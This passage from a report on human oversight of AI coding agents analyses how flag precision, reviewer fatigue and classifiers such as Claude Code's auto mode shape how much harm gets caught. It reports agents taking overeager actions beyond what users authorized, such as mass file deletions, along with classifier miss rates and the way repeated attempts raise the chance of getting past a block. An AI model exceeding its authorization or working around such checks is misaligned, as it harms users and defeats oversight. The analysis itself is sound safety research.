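Yu and colleagues rely most on the decline in comments. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. However, a comment usually records a problem or a question, so even careful reviewers would comment less if the code improved. Better code could also explain why the reviewers whose approvals rose most cut their comments most.

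The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the agents' code quality, and that all four main agents in the data received updates during 2025. Some of the rise in approvals is therefore probably justified. To find out how much, researchers would have to count the defects in approved code over time, since careless approval would let more through and better agents would produce fewer.

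### Users who switch the prompts off

Many people respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. Also, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

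The approval rate excludes actions that run without a prompt. In a session without prompts or any other check, the system catch rate is zero, however careful the user is.

Experienced users turn off approval prompts more often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic describes this as growing trust, but notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the increase may come from users changing the settings to give the agent the independence they prefer.

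Experienced users may also supervise more by interrupting the agent than by approving each action. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Interrupting takes less effort than approving each action, and it may work well when an agent gradually goes off course. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching does little to prevent such commands, which may finish before anyone reacts.

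Letting agents act without approval prompts played a part in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. Like other collections of incidents, these reports can't show how often turning off prompts leads to harm, and they don't show that users would have stopped the damage if prompted.

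## How much precision is enough

No experiment seems to have established how precise flags must be to keep reviewers attentive. A developer can still calculate the minimum precision at which a single flag is worth a person's time, which is often well below the 3% in the earlier example. But that calculation leaves out how one flag affects the review of the next, and including this effect can reverse the conclusion. Engineers in other fields have proposed limits for their own alarms, though most of these are not based on the precision of rare-event flags.

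### What one flag is worth

The earlier rule was that a check pays on average if precision exceeds *C*/*H*, the cost of the check divided by the harm it prevents. That rule assumed that anyone who checks a harmful action will stop it. If the reviewer stops only a share *c* of the harmful actions, the break-even precision is higher:

break-even precision = *C* / (*c* × *H*)

If checking an action costs $100 and a harmful action causes a $50,000 loss, the break-even precision is 0.2% with a perfect reviewer and 0.27% with one who catches 75% of harmful actions.

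A careless review is cheaper but stops fewer harmful actions. Suppose a reviewer glances at each flag for ten seconds, which costs about $0.28 at the same hourly rate, and stops 13.6% of harmful actions, the same share that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. The break-even precision is then about 0.004%, or one harmful action in 24,000 flags. By this rule, a developer should flag nearly every action, because each review costs so little.

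DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule from the agent's side. If the agent escalates, the company pays for a person's labor. If it acts, the company pays the cost of an error multiplied by the chance that the agent is wrong. The agent should therefore escalate whenever its probability of being right is below

threshold = 1 − (labor cost / error cost)

With the figures above, the threshold is 99.8%. Here "right" has to mean that the action does no harm, since most of an agent's mistakes are harmless. The threshold is so high that an agent that overstates its chances by only 0.2 percentage points will take twice the risk that the rule allows, because it will act alone at a true probability of 99.6%.

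DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the thresholds that eight language models use in practice, none of them a current frontier model. The models made predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films, after reading how accurate a simple rule had been in similar cases. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would usually have escalated even when certain to be right. Models from the same company differed widely, and size didn't predict the threshold.

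Telling models how much worse an error is than an escalation helped some of them. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, and allowed it more reasoning, it made the better choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. A small model that they trained to write out the calculation was almost always correct, but its accuracy fell to about 84% when it had to guess the accuracy figure used in the calculation. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but an agent also needs a good estimate of its own chance of error, and the published uncertainty scores estimate this poorly.

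The break-even point also varies widely between uses, so no single precision can suit both content moderation and changes to a production database. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) set the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. They based this on reviewers' pay and the business a company loses when errors drive customers away. At that ratio, a review would be worthwhile under the simple rule only if the model had more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

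Both papers assume that the person who receives a case always gets it right. Under that assumption, the only downside of a flag is the labor of reviewing it, no matter how many flags came before.

### When each flag changes the review of the next

To include the reviewer's behavior, let the reviewer catch rate depend on both precision *p* and review load *n*, the number of flags per reviewer:

harmful actions stopped = harmful actions proposed × flag recall × *c*(*p*, *n*)

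In a new example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a week, and 10 of them are harmful. The developer can choose among three thresholds for the uncertainty score, and one reviewer checks every flagged action. The catch rates in the table are assumptions.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag recall | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
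| Flags per week | 1,009 | 108 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.4% | 50% |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Assumed reviewer catch rate | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

The low threshold flags the largest number of harmful actions but stops the fewest. The middle threshold stops slightly more than the high one, although its precision is only 7.4%. So even if precision strongly affects reviewers, the most precise setting isn't necessarily the safest, because it leaves half of the harmful actions unflagged.

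This ranking depends on the assumed catch rates. If the reviewer caught 75% at every threshold, the low threshold would be best, stopping 7.1 harmful actions compared with 6.0 at the middle threshold and 3.8 at the high one. If the catch rate at the middle threshold were 50% instead of 60%, the high threshold would be best, stopping 4.5 harmful actions compared with 4.0 at the middle one. With the middle rate kept at 60%, the low threshold stops more harmful actions than the middle one if its catch rate is above 51%.

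The signal detection model from earlier can be used to calculate catch rates, rather than assume them, for a reviewer who always sets the best possible cutoff. The next table shows how many of the 10 harmful actions this reviewer would stop, with the same ability as before (a *d′* of 2).

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrong rejection | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
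| Equal | 0.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 31 times | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 500 times | 9.1 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Each threshold is best in one of the rows. Reviewers who weigh a miss far more heavily than a wrong rejection do best with the low threshold, though those who weigh it 500 times as heavily would also reject about 410 harmless actions a week. Reviewers who want to be right as often as possible need the high threshold. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people respond more to how rare a target is than to how harmful it is to miss one, which makes the bottom row the least realistic of the three.

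The signal detection model includes precision but not load, and the two call for different remedies. Suppose the company in the first table kept the low threshold and hired ten reviewers, so that each had about 101 flags a week. If load alone had lowered the catch rate, the rate would return to around 60%, and the team would stop 5.7 harmful actions, more than under any other setting in that table. If low precision alone had lowered it, the rate would stay at 20%, and the team would stop 1.9. The hospital studies couldn't separate these two causes, and the studies of people reviewing agents haven't either.

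The cost of one more flag can now include its effect on the others. Let *q* be the probability that the extra flag concerns a harmful action, *K* the number of harmful actions already flagged, and *d* the amount by which one more flag lowers the catch rate. The extra flag pays if

*q* × *c* × *H* > *C* + *d* × *K* × *H*

In the first table, going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 901 flags and lowers the catch rate by 40 percentage points, or about 0.044 points per flag. With eight harmful actions already flagged and $50,000 at stake in each, every extra flag adds about $178 in expected losses because reviewers catch fewer of those eight. This raises the cost of a flag from $100 to $278 and its break-even precision from 0.33% to 0.93%.

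A developer also has to apply this test to the flags added by lowering the threshold, not to the average over all flags. At the low threshold, 0.9% of all flags concern harmful actions, well above the 0.2% break-even for a perfect reviewer. But the 901 added flags contain only 1.5 harmful actions, a precision of 0.17%. Checking them would cost about $90,000 and prevent at most $75,000 of damage. At these costs, the low threshold would be a bad choice even if reviewers never tired.

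### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off for coding agents. Turan labeled 125 proposed actions by hand, many of them deliberately difficult. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who was perfect up to a certain number of reviews and then got worse:

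reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th review and to one in five from the 65th onward. Turan tried every threshold for three capacities and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

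| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. But with a reviewer who never made mistakes, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because Turan weighted letting through the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

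Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from that assumption. A reader can predict most of the last column from the formula alone. With a capacity of 25, average reliability over 125 reviews is about 48%, so a little over half of the dangerous actions should get through, close to the 57% in the table. If the capacity were 125, the simulated reviewer would never tire and escalating everything would stop every dangerous action. The simulation shows that too much review can be harmful if people tire in this way, but it doesn't show whether they do.

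The simulated reviewer behind the curve is also unrealistic, because it never recovers, even overnight, and makes no mistakes while fresh. More importantly for precision, its reliability depends only on the number of reviews, not on how many were false alarms. Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including those that only warranted approval, so even escalating everything gives a precision of 66%. The simulation therefore models the effect of review load, and can't be used to predict how a reviewer would treat flags that are 97% false.

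Precision also depends heavily on who decides what counts as dangerous, as Turan's labels show. Three simulated reviewers, language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about rules, labeled the same 125 actions. The cautious one considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. If the system escalated all 125, its precision would be 64% by the cautious standard and 30% by the pragmatic one. Language models playing roles are a rough substitute for people, but many of the flags a cautious developer counts as true could well look false to a pragmatic reviewer.

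### Deferring to people whose performance changes

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer that drops the usual assumption that the expert's performance is constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives the system a running count of the cases it has sent to the expert. The simulated expert improves while warming up, then declines. In one of the paper's curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and falls toward 70%. Because each case moves the expert along this curve, the system learns to save the expert for cases where the help is worth most, within a set budget.

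On image-classification tasks, this method was more accurate than earlier methods that sent the expert the same share of cases. But the experts followed the kind of curve that Zhang and colleagues had built into the test, and, like Turan's reviewer, they didn't recover during a session.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends fewer cases when performance drops, without assuming a particular curve. The researchers tested it with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy of real people labeling small photographs. These people included nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Their results show that such declines happen, but the researchers picked them because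 their accuracy had fallen, so the results are little evidence of how common or large the problem is.

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, so the tired radiologists raised more false alarms, but the drop doesn't show that they missed more cancers. A reviewer of agent actions who changed in the same way would reject more harmless actions as the day went on, whereas most people worry that reviewers will approve actions without thinking.

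A system like this also needs prompt feedback on whether the expert was right. For an agent's actions, that often never becomes clear, because an approved action that did no visible damage may still have caused a problem that nobody has noticed yet.

Another approach treats the experts' abilities as fixed and limits how many cases each one gets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) assigns cases under such limits and accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others. A company can apply these limits more easily than a fatigue curve, because it only has to decide how many flags each reviewer can reasonably handle.

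### The 70% rule for automation

The best-known threshold in research on imperfect alarms is a reliability of 0.70. Wickens and Dixon proposed it in 2007 after comparing people's performance with and without automated aids in 16 studies. For each of 35 comparisons, they recorded whether the aid had made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, and fitted a line relating these results to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77).

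Reliability in this sense is the share of all cases the automation gets right, including the harmless ones it correctly ignores, so it is very different from precision. At the low threshold in the example above, the detector classifies 90% of all actions correctly, well above 0.70, but 99% of its flags are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time, so almost any detector passes this test when harmful actions are rare.

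The figure is also less certain than it looks. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. They found a similar crossing point of 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. Only two studies included a comparison in which automation made average performance worse, and both came from the same research group. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point.

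Rein and colleagues looked for a similar cutoff in precision and couldn't find one. Precision had no reliable relationship with how much the automation helped. In one study, an aid with 23% precision greatly improved students' performance on a visual search task. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with an alert that had 56% precision monitored the gauge worse than students with no alert. The tasks differed too much for precision alone to explain the results. No aid in the analysis had a known precision below 23%, so we can't learn from these studies what happens at 3%.

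The agency wanted a cutoff to judge software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Whether the software passed depended on which harmless encounters the analysts counted. Its measured reliability was above the whole interval when they included many pairs of aircraft that the software had correctly ignored, and below it when they included none. A developer could raise an agent detector's measured reliability the same way by counting thousands of file reads that nobody would have flagged.

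### Limits for tools that check code

Software companies have set limits on false alarms that are closer to limits on precision. Google's automated checks comment on code while a colleague reviews it. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), Google requires that fewer than 10% of a check's comments be "effective false positives", which are comments that the developer saw but took no positive action on. Checks that stop a program from being built must produce no effective false positives.

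These percentages are shares of the flags, not of the harmless cases, so a 10% limit corresponds to a precision of at least 90%. But Google classifies warnings by how developers respond, so a correct warning counts as false if the developer misunderstands it, and a mistaken one doesn't if it still leads to tidier code. This definition would work badly for agent flags because it would count every harmful action that a careless reviewer approved as a false alarm, which might lead the system's developer to raise the threshold for flagging.

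Sadowski and colleagues say that one of them first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it has suited developers and matches limits at other companies. Google had reasons to be strict, because in 2009 its engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from an earlier tool and fixed only 16% of the problems. False positives were one reason the company later dropped that tool from code review. Coverity, which sells bug-finding software, aimed in 2010 for fewer than 20% false reports from its established checks. It found that above 30%, people began to ignore the tool and dismiss real bugs as false.

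Such limits suit products that people can stop using. If a check fails to meet the limit, the company can remove it, and tests or human reviewers may still find the bugs it would have caught. If a detector misses a harmful agent action, there may be no later safeguard to catch it. The target would also be extremely hard to meet. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches half of those, 90% precision allows only about one false flag per 18,000 harmless actions.

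### Alarms per hour in chemical plants

Standards for chemical plants and refineries limit the number of alarms rather than setting a minimum precision. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits from three widely used documents. The long-term target is about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console. Two in ten minutes are "sub-optimal", more than two are "poor", and more than ten are a flood. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to understand an alarm, act on it and see the plant respond.

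The trade magazine Chemical Engineering, citing the same documents, says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. It adds that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies whose staff sat on the committees. They are informed opinions, not experimental measurements of when operators begin to miss problems. IEC (2022) and EEMUA (2024) have since published new editions of two of the documents.

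The reviewer in this report's first example gets 103 flags in an eight-hour day. That is a little over two every ten minutes, which would narrowly count as poor. The target would allow 48 a day, but the right limit depends on how long a review takes. If finding out which programs use a folder takes an hour, eight flags fill the day, and a reviewer who got 48 would have to approve most of them without a proper check.

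Meeting a load limit doesn't guarantee good precision. A reviewer who gets 48 flags a day gets 240 in a five-day week, and if eight of those concern harmful actions, precision is 3.3%. The plant standards can leave precision out because they define an alarm as a problem that requires the operator to act, so an alarm that needs no response is a fault for engineers to remove. A flag for uncertainty can't meet that definition, because its purpose is to find out whether anyone needs to act.

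### Why low precision can be the right choice

Any limit on false alarms faces the objection that low precision is sensible when a miss does great harm. Roulston and Smith (2004) make this point with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They suppose that answering the boy takes six villagers an hour each, at $10 an hour, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and prevents a $600 loss, so the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false without anyone having made a mistake. On this view, the villagers were wrong to stop coming after two or three false alarms.

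Laboratory evidence supports a lower alert threshold in some conditions. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft that might come too close. With a lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alerts, but their accuracy and tracking improved. They concluded that designers can justify more false alarms because of the harm misses can cause. But more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, and the lower threshold raised recall from 78% to 91% while reducing precision only from 78% to 72%. When harmful cases are rare, the same gain in recall usually reduces precision far more.

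Roulston and Smith's main point is that forecasters have to deal with the villagers as they are. They assume that people comply with fewer warnings as false alarms increase, and then look for the threshold that minimizes total losses. In their simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a threshold of 30% gets 30% compliance. If a response costs very little compared with the loss, the loss that warnings prevent is proportional to

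*t* × (1 − *t*²)

where *t* is the threshold. The first factor is compliance, and the second reflects how much of the danger the warnings cover. The product is largest at *t* = 1/√3, or about 58%. With perfect compliance, the best threshold would have been close to zero. At 58%, only about 21% of warnings would be false.

This is the same trade-off as in the three-threshold example, and it also depends on an assumption about how people respond to false alarms, which Roulston and Smith describe as poorly understood. Their more general version gives a less extreme answer. When responding costs 1% of the potential loss and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of a 1% threshold can cut total costs by more than half. But that result requires confident forecasts to be common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of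 false alarms, a higher threshold saves less than 5%, because few forecasts are confident enough to trigger a warning.

Agent flags probably resemble the second case. Uncertainty scores are seldom strong evidence that an action is harmful, so a developer who raises the threshold will usually lose real cases along with false ones. The detector in the three-threshold example could reach 50% precision and still flag half of the harmful actions. Published uncertainty scores suggest that a realistic detector would do worse, which would make the high threshold look worse than it does in the example.

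A developer might instead ask customers how many false alarms they would accept. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests their answers would be unreliable. Each of the 207 participants would lose $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black, unless they paid $5 for protection. The researchers told them how likely a black ball was, how often a warning signal would give a false alarm and how often it would miss a black ball, then asked what they would pay for the signal.

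For someone who cares only about average earnings, the signal is worth the amount by which it reduces their average loss. Suppose that 10% of balls are black. Without a signal, their best choice is to go unprotected, at an average loss of $2. If a signal catches every black ball and falsely warns about 10% of the others, they buy protection 19% of the time, at an average cost of $0.95, so the signal is worth $1.05. If it falsely warns about a third of the others, they buy protection 40% of the time, at an average cost of $2, so it is worth nothing. Its precision is then 25%, which is the break-even point because protection costs $5 and an unprotected black ball costs $20.

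Participants paid too much for poor signals and too little for good ones. When black balls were unlikely, they didn't reduce their offers enough as false alarms became more common. Ugarov and colleagues think that people tend to treat false alarms and misses as equivalent, without considering how often each will occur. Harmful agent actions are much rarer than the black balls were, so buyers who reason this way would choose detectors with too many false alarms. The participants could also count the money they spent on each warning, whereas a company that buys an imprecise detector uses up its reviewers' attention as well, which is much harder to see.

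## Raising precision before a person is asked

A developer can save reviewers' attention by letting software handle most flags before a person sees them. As a result, some harm usually goes undetected, and the software can also hide information a reviewer would have wanted.

### A second check on every flag

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether a proposed action may run. The classifier has two stages. The first takes the user's messages and the agent's actions as input and outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage takes the same input but writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a small share of them.

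The table gives Anthropic's error rates for each stage. The miss rates are based on the 52 real dangerous actions mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls "overeager" because the agent went beyond what the user authorized. The last three rows assume a base rate.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
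| Flags per 100,000 actions, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 8,585 | 483 |
| Precision, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 1.1% | 17% |
| Precision, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 0.1% | 2% |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage raises precision from about 1% to about 17%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, precision reaches only about 2%, so a reviewer would still go through about 49 flags to find one harmful action.

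The second stage also dismisses about 10 of the 93 harmful actions that the first stage flags per 100,000 actions. If people review the remaining flags, a higher catch rate could easily make up this loss. Raising the rate by an eighth, for example from 40% to 45%, would be enough to stop more harm overall, and removing 94% of the flags might well raise it that much.

In auto mode, however, the classifier blocks actions without asking anyone, so the extra misses directly lower the system's catch rate, from about 93% to 83%, in exchange for fewer needless blocks. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff with its automatic code reviewer, accepting slightly lower recall because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

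The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If the classifier missed 30% of harmful actions, precision would fall only from 17% to 15%, but about 75% more harmful actions would get through.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had fallen from 12% to 7% after improvements. These attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so neither figure shows how often it misses problems in ordinary work. The announcement doesn't give a new false-positive rate, so we can't tell whether the improvements reduced precision.

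An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found far more misses. It used 128 prompts written so that the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because it exempts some types of action from review. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

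It blocked about 30% of harmful actions and 32% of harmless ones, so a block did not indicate whether an action was harmful. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the deliberately ambiguous tasks. But ambiguous cases are the ones an uncertainty score is supposed to escalate, so this kind of second check may work worst on the flags where it is most needed.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

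A second check adds little if it makes mistakes on the same actions as the first. Suppose a developer checks the 8,585 first-stage flags in the table with a second model that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless ones. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about 425 false flags remain, and precision is about 17%.

But the first check has already picked out the harmless actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder that is in fact unused. If the second check wrongly flags half of those, about 4,250 false flags remain and precision is only 2%. A developer should test the second check on actions that the first has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary actions can be misleading.

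Anthropic's second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, even though both stages see the same input. The first stage probably raises many of them because it answers quickly and has instructions to be cautious, and careful reasoning can correct them.

Misses are harder to correct than false alarms. A second stage that sees only flagged actions can't catch anything the first stage let through. Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misread the user's consent, and another model reading the same messages could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

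Giving the classifier new information can help more than getting a second opinion. Claude Code now checks whether a project has unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Most of Anthropic's improvements after Apollo's first attacks gave the classifier more context of this kind. If the classifier is unsure about a deletion, the system could look up which programs have recently opened the folder.

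A second check can also inherit the agent's own errors. To prevent this, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier sees, so a confident but mistaken claim that a folder is unused can't influence the decision. It also removes most tool results. The classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results. But without them, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

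### Sending the flag back to the agent

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. Claude Code escalates to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

This makes false alarms cheaper. In the earlier cost example, a person's $100 check was worthwhile only if precision was above 0.2%. If the agent instead tries another approach for ten cents, the break-even precision falls to 0.0002%. Some false blocks will cost more than ten cents, because the agent may give up on something the user needed.

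The person also gets far fewer interruptions. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions, compared with about 235 with the first stage alone. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with figures from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A separate model reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval,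 the user would have had to answer all 720 prompts.

These figures also give a rough upper limit on the base rate of harmful actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. If it did equally well on real actions, and all seven rejections were correct, about eight of the 10,000 actions (0.08%) were harmful, not counting any harm inside the sandbox. The precision of the 720 manual prompts would then have been about 1%. If some of the rejections were false alarms, both figures would be lower.

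Far fewer flags reach a person this way, but most of them may still be false alarms. An agent's next attempt often resembles the one before, so the classifier can make the same mistake several times in a row. If false alarms occurred independently, a run of three would start only about once in 16 million harmless actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

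Every new attempt also gives the classifier another chance to miss a harmful action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of being missed, an agent that made up to three attempts at the same harmful result would succeed 43% of the time. If the classifier's errors across attempts were correlated, the figure would be closer to 17%. Both companies limit repeated attempts, partly for this reason.

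The person also sees less of what the agent tried to do. Claude Code shows a notification when it blocks an action and keeps a list of recent blocks, but nobody has to read it. If the agent twice tried to delete another team's folder, a reviewer who decided every flag would notice and might stop the task, but a user who looks only at the finished work may never find out.

Anthropic originally ended unattended runs once the agent reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

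### Exempting actions that can be undone

Claude Code sends only some actions to the classifier. The agent can read and search most files without this check, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit most files in the project folder without the check, because the user can review the changes and restore earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer generally go to the classifier.

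With a sandbox, more actions can run without review. The one described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. It reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

Unlike an uncertainty flag, a sandbox works even when the agent is confidently wrong about what an action will do. In one case, an agent deleted 48,000 files by following links out of a test environment. A sandbox could have protected many of those files if they were outside the permitted folder and the sandbox worked out where each link led before checking whether that location was allowed, as Anthropic recommends.

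Sandboxes still allow some harm. According to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, an agent with network access can leak any data it can read, and one that can write to the project folder can damage the code there. Isolation can also hide the agent from a company's security team. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, ran in a virtual machine that customers' security software couldn't monitor. Administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring.

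Developers can then reserve human review for actions that are irreversible or affect other people. If 0.8% of the 10,000 weekly actions in the first example were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, asking the reviewer about only those would mean 16 decisions a day instead of 103. If eight of the 20 harmful actions were irreversible, the reviewer would see all eight, and precision would be 10% without any detector.

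The other 12 harmful actions would run without review. That may be acceptable if someone notices the damage while it can still be undone. Restoring an old version of billing code is easy, for example, but it doesn't help customers who have already paid the wrong amount. The system also has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. An agent that wrongly believes it is deleting a test copy will probably also believe that the deletion does no lasting harm, so a fixed rule for all deletions outside the project is safer than the agent's judgment.

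Some users already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and an engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent works on production systems. The article promotes auto mode and doesn't measure whether these reviewers catch more mistakes.

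Even a precise flag is of little use if the reviewer can't judge the flagged action. Anthropic argues that people who don't write software shouldn't have to decide whether a shell command is safe. For these users, it recommends that administrators set a fixed boundary with no option to approve exceptions.

### One decision for many actions

Grouping related actions also reduces the number of decisions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan. It normally can't edit source files until the user approves the plan.

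Suppose each plan covers 50 actions and one action in 1,000 is harmful. If harmful actions occur independently, about 5% of plans contain at least one. Reviewing 10,000 actions by plan would then take 200 decisions, about 10 of them on plans that contain a harmful action. Reviewing each action separately would take 10,000 decisions to find the same harmful actions, at a precision of 0.1%. If harmful actions cluster, fewer plans will contain one.

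However, the harmful step is harder to spot in a plan. A plan might include the step "remove unused folders", which looks reasonable whether or not the folders are unused. It also can't include actions the agent improvises later when something goes wrong. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them, but not that they notice the harmful steps.

Approving a plan also doesn't settle which commands the user has agreed to. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the specific branch of code that the agent would overwrite. The approval then covers only that action unless the user says otherwise. Under this standard, approving a general plan can replace many routine prompts, but it shouldn't count as permission for a dangerous step that the plan doesn't name.

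Grouping is easier when many flags have the same cause. In the Illinois security data, one attack produced nearly all of the alerts for successful attacks, so a single decision could have covered them. But a wrong decision then applies to the whole group, including any harmful action that software mistakenly grouped with harmless ones.

### Flags that state a likelihood

A flag can also show the reviewer how likely it is to be real. Human factors researchers call this a likelihood alarm. The three thresholds in the earlier example would divide the 1,009 weekly flags into three groups.

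| Stated likelihood | Flags per week | Harmful actions among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Medium | 98 | 3 | 3% |
| Low | 901 | 1.5 | 0.2% |

Overall precision is still 0.9%, but the reviewer no longer has to treat all flags alike. At the costs used earlier, a perfect reviewer should check every flag in the top two groups. The lowest group's precision, 0.17%, is just below the break-even point.

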